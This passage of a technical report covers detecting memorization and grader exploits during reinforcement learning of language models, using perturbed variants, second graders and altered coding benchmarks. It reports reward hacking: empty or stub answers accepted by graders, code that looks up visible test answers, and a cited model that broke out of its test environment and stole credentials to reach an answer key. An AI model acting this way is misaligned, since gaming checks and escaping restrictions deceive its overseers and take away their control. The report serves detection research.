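Sampling four rollouts for each of 800 originals and 1,600 variants produces 9,600 rollouts per checkpoint. A training run with 128 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem generates 2,048 rollouts per step, so each test takes about as much generation as five training steps and requires no weight updates. Measuring diversity takes more generation because the Min-kNN Distance compares 32 rollouts per problem, but a subset of the problems would be enough. Writing the variants may well take the most work. *MATH-Perturb*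 needed twelve PhD students to alter 279 problems.

### Testing repeatedly, and acting on the results

Five tests at the 5% threshold could give a false alarm in up to 23% of runs with no memorization (1 − 0.95⁵). The real figure would be lower because every checkpoint is tested on the same problems, so the results are correlated. A 1% threshold for each test would keep the overall rate to 5% at most, but an effect would have to be 9.4 points, rather than 7.7, for the monitor to detect it 80% of the time. The developer could instead keep the 5% threshold and check any alarm on tracked and control problems held in reserve.

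Using the results to guide the run can bias them. Suppose a developer releases whichever of five checkpoints has the smallest double difference. If the true value is the same at all five and their errors are independent, the smallest reading will be about 3.2 points too low on average. This happens even if the variants were never in the training data, because the developer used them to choose the model.

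The standard remedy is a third set of problems. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, recommends using one held-out set after each epoch to decide when to stop training, and a separate test set for the final evaluation. For the monitor, this means reserving some controls, tracked problems and variants for the final evaluation.

Developers do not always keep these roles apart. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that its researchers used training rewards to choose the length of their database-query runs, and did not look at test accuracy, to avoid overfitting to one benchmark. For mathematics, however, they chose the length by watching average benchmark scores.

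### Reading the measurements together

The table shows how to interpret combinations of results. "Diversity" means rollout diversity on the tracked problems.

| Tracked originals | Tracked variants | Control originals | Diversity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise equally | Rise equally | Falls as much as on controls | General skill, or a grader exploit that works everywhere |
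| Rise | Little change | Little change | Falls more than on controls | Memorized answers |
| Rise | Rise if renumbered, but not if the structure changes | Little change | Falls more than on controls | Fixed solution paths |
| Rise | Both kinds rise | Little change or fall | May fall more than on controls | Methods that suit the tracked problems, or forgetting elsewhere |
| Keep rising | Level off | Level off | Keeps falling | Overtraining, possibly with memorization |
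| Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Any | Too little room for a gap |
| Fall | Fall | Fall | Changes abruptly | Unstable training |

The overtraining pattern resembles a 20-epoch run in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 leveled off early, while its success rate on the training problems kept rising.

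Forgetting can lower control accuracy without memorization. In *RLoop* (2025), the share of problems that a model could solve at one checkpoint but not at a later one often exceeded 10% and reached 35%. Training may preserve the model's ability to solve the tracked problems while it forgets how to solve others. If accuracy on the tracked variants doesn't fall either, memorized answers don't explain the drop in control accuracy.

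The diversity reading needs to be compared with more than one earlier checkpoint. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measures the share of workable types of opening step that appear among a model's correct solutions. The share rose from 18% before training to 54% at step 50, then fell to 25% by step 275. A developer who compared only the first and last values would see an increase and miss the drop after step 50.

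Falling diversity can also have a technical cause. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, studied a 30-billion-parameter model for which the rollout software and the weight-update software gave slightly different token probabilities. When they corrected for the mismatch, token entropy fell more slowly and validation scores improved. Memorization cannot explain that part of the fall in entropy, because the training problems were the same with and without the correction.

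### An exploit that works on every variant

The main problem the monitor misses is an exploit of the grader that works on any problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and describes several such exploits. In one study, a language-model grader tended to accept responses that merely opened like a solution. After the policy was trained against this grader, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted.

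An empty answer that the grader accepts earns the reward whether or not the model has seen the problem in training. All four accuracies, across tracked originals, controls and variants, therefore approach 100%, and the double difference stays at zero. If the monitor uses the same grader as training, this looks like very successful training.

Scoring the model with a second grader during training can reveal the exploit. Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on their train puzzles for about 500 steps, using the faulty grader for the reward, and also scored it with the stricter grader that renames the trains. The two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the faulty grader's score kept climbing while the stricter grader's leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the stricter grader supplied the reward instead, the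 gap stayed near zero.

The second judge has to make different mistakes from the first. For mathematics, it could be a template's formula combined with a person who reads the solution, and for code, it could be a set of tests the model never sees. Adding more language models as judges helps less than adding the same number of independent judges would, because the models make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

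The second judge only needs to examine a random sample of accepted rollouts. If a developer checks 59 and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted rollouts are wrong (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks. The developer can also look for defects in the grader before training, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends, by giving it many deliberately wrong responses to see which ones it accepts.

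The model's written reasoning can also provide evidence of memorization. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to read a more advanced model's reasoning during training. This detected exploits in coding tasks much better than reading only the model's actions and outputs. But a model can give a memorized answer without saying so in its reasoning, so this method can't replace the variants.

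Undetected exploits can have effects beyond a misleading score. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model comparable to Anthropic's Opus that was trained on many tasks with exploitable graders. The model learned to exploit the graders, and later, in simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and stole credentials to get an answer key.

### Why training records are not enough

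A developer might hope that a clever enough program could find accepted wrong answers in the training records alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no program can guarantee this. They write *R*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the grader accepts response *y* to problem *x*, and *c*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the response is truly correct. Both are 0 otherwise. The proof makes these assumptions:

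- The grader stays the same throughout training.
- It accepts every correct response, so *c* is never greater than *R*.
- The records can include every problem, rollout, verdict, probability and weight, but no information about correctness except the grader's verdicts.
- The model has some chance of giving correct responses and some chance of giving wrong ones that the grader accepts.

Under these assumptions, for every monitor that uses only the records and every accepted response, there is an assignment of correct and incorrect labels, consistent with the grader, under which the monitor mislabels that response with probability at least one half.

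The proof swaps the labels. Start with one possible assignment, *c*₁, and define a second:

*c*₂ = *R* − *c*₁

The assignments *c*₁ and *c*₂ both label every rejected response incorrect, but they give opposite labels to every accepted response. Training uses *R* and never *c*, so with the same random choices it produces the same records under both assignments. The monitor must then give the same verdict under both, which is right under one assignment and wrong under the other. If the monitor makes random choices, its error probabilities under the two assignments add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more.

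In the train puzzles, for example, the grader accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of eastbound trains. The records would be identical if the developer had wanted a list and considered rules to be mistakes, so the monitor can distinguish the two cases only if its input includes information about what the developer wanted.

Variants with independently verified answers help because they rule out some of the assignments. Variants marked by the same grader do not, because they only add verdicts of the same kind. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help either, since both assignments contain errors. Dropping the assumption that the grader accepts every correct response would only add possible assignments. Real graders often reject correct responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

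The result is about guarantees, so a monitor may still work well in a particular case. A person who reads the puzzle will usually see that a list is not a rule, but they do so using knowledge that isn't in the records.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small Qwen2 model to replace digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The exploit worked on prompts outside the training set, so control problems would not have revealed it. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of responses to test prompts were correct.

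### Altered coding and agent tasks

Variants are harder to make for coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from public Python projects. The agent must change a project's code so that the issue's tests pass.

The researchers reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A translation program handled the renaming by showing the agent the new names and converting its commands back to the old ones, so a class called QuerySet might appear everywhere as LedgerSuite. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the benchmark's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

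The table shows the percentage of issues that each model resolved.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

Rewording had little effect, while renaming lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. With all the changes combined, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of earlier exposure.

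As a control, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after its release. It resolved 17.27% of them in each form, which gives a double difference of 11.2 points. This is the study's best evidence that familiarity, rather than extra difficulty, caused the drop. But 17.27% is only 19 issues. If the changes had reduced the score by about 24%, as they did on the older benchmark, the model would have lost four or five issues, and chance could hide a loss that small.

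Familiarity with a project is also different from memorizing a solution. On one issue from Django, a widely used web framework, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix. It had apparently learned where to look in the original code. Professionals who work with Django have the same knowledge, and most developers would want a model to have it. Comparing the drop on trained issues with the drop on untrained issues from the same project would distinguish familiarity from memorization.

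Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, altered the same benchmark to make agents read more files. They routed imports through chains of extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put decoys beside it, and moved constants into separate files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. These changes add work, and no issues served as controls, so the 17-point drop is weak evidence of memorization.

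Changing the tests can reveal other shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes "visible-test overfitting", in which an agent writes code that checks for the specific inputs or file names in the tests it can see. Hidden tests with different values would expose this. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, and kept back tests that combined those features. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table.

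Ordinary bugs probably account for some of the difference between the two scores, which Zhao and colleagues call a "reward hacking gap". Features are harder to get working together than alone, and the weaker models had larger gaps. Hidden tests that check the same features with new values would be a cleaner test of memorized inputs.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests to contradict the task's instructions, so an agent can pass only by breaking those instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong. Hiding the tests reduced such passes to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the normal tasks. The models tested all date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Running a few impossible tasks at each checkpoint could catch exploits that leave no gap between scores on the original and perturbed tasks.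 EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly proposes including easily exploitable "canary" problems in an evaluation set.

Running the full monitor on agent tasks would take a lot of compute. DeepSeek-v4-Flash read about 3.7 million tokens per fully altered issue, so one attempt at each of 400 such issues would take about 1.5 billion tokens. A developer might have to use fewer tasks and checkpoints, and would then detect only larger effects.

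### Responding to a gap

A gap alone is not a reason to stop training, because accuracy on other problems may still be improving, as it was in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. If control accuracy is still rising, the developer can continue the run and deal with the memorized problems. If it has leveled off or begun to fall, further epochs offer little benefit, so it makes sense to stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

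Retiring problems from the pool stops training from strengthening their memorized solutions, but it may not remove them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations* reports that later checkpoints recalled wrong answers learned early in training about as well as earlier checkpoints did. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced the memorization by only 0.52 points on average. If correct answers persist in the same way, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the memorization to remove them. Results from individual problems can suggest which ones to retire, but with only a few rollouts each, some choices will be wrong. The tracked problems are also only a sample, so the developer would have to test the rest of the pool to find other memorized problems.

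Another response is to regenerate the problems from templates, with new numbers in each epoch. Memorized answers then stop earning rewards, but a fixed solution path still earns them.

Refreshing the pool with renumbered problems also weakens the monitor, because a small gap on renumbered variants then shows only that the model can do what it has practiced. Structure-changed variants are still useful as long as they stay out of training. If the developer trains on those too, the model may learn the usual ways of changing a problem, and the monitor will need new kinds of changes.

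A zero gap between the two graders also stops being independent evidence once the stricter grader supplies the reward, because an exploit that survives the renaming would get full marks from both. To keep an independent check, the developer can decide before training which templates, alterations and judging methods can be used in training and which are reserved for testing.
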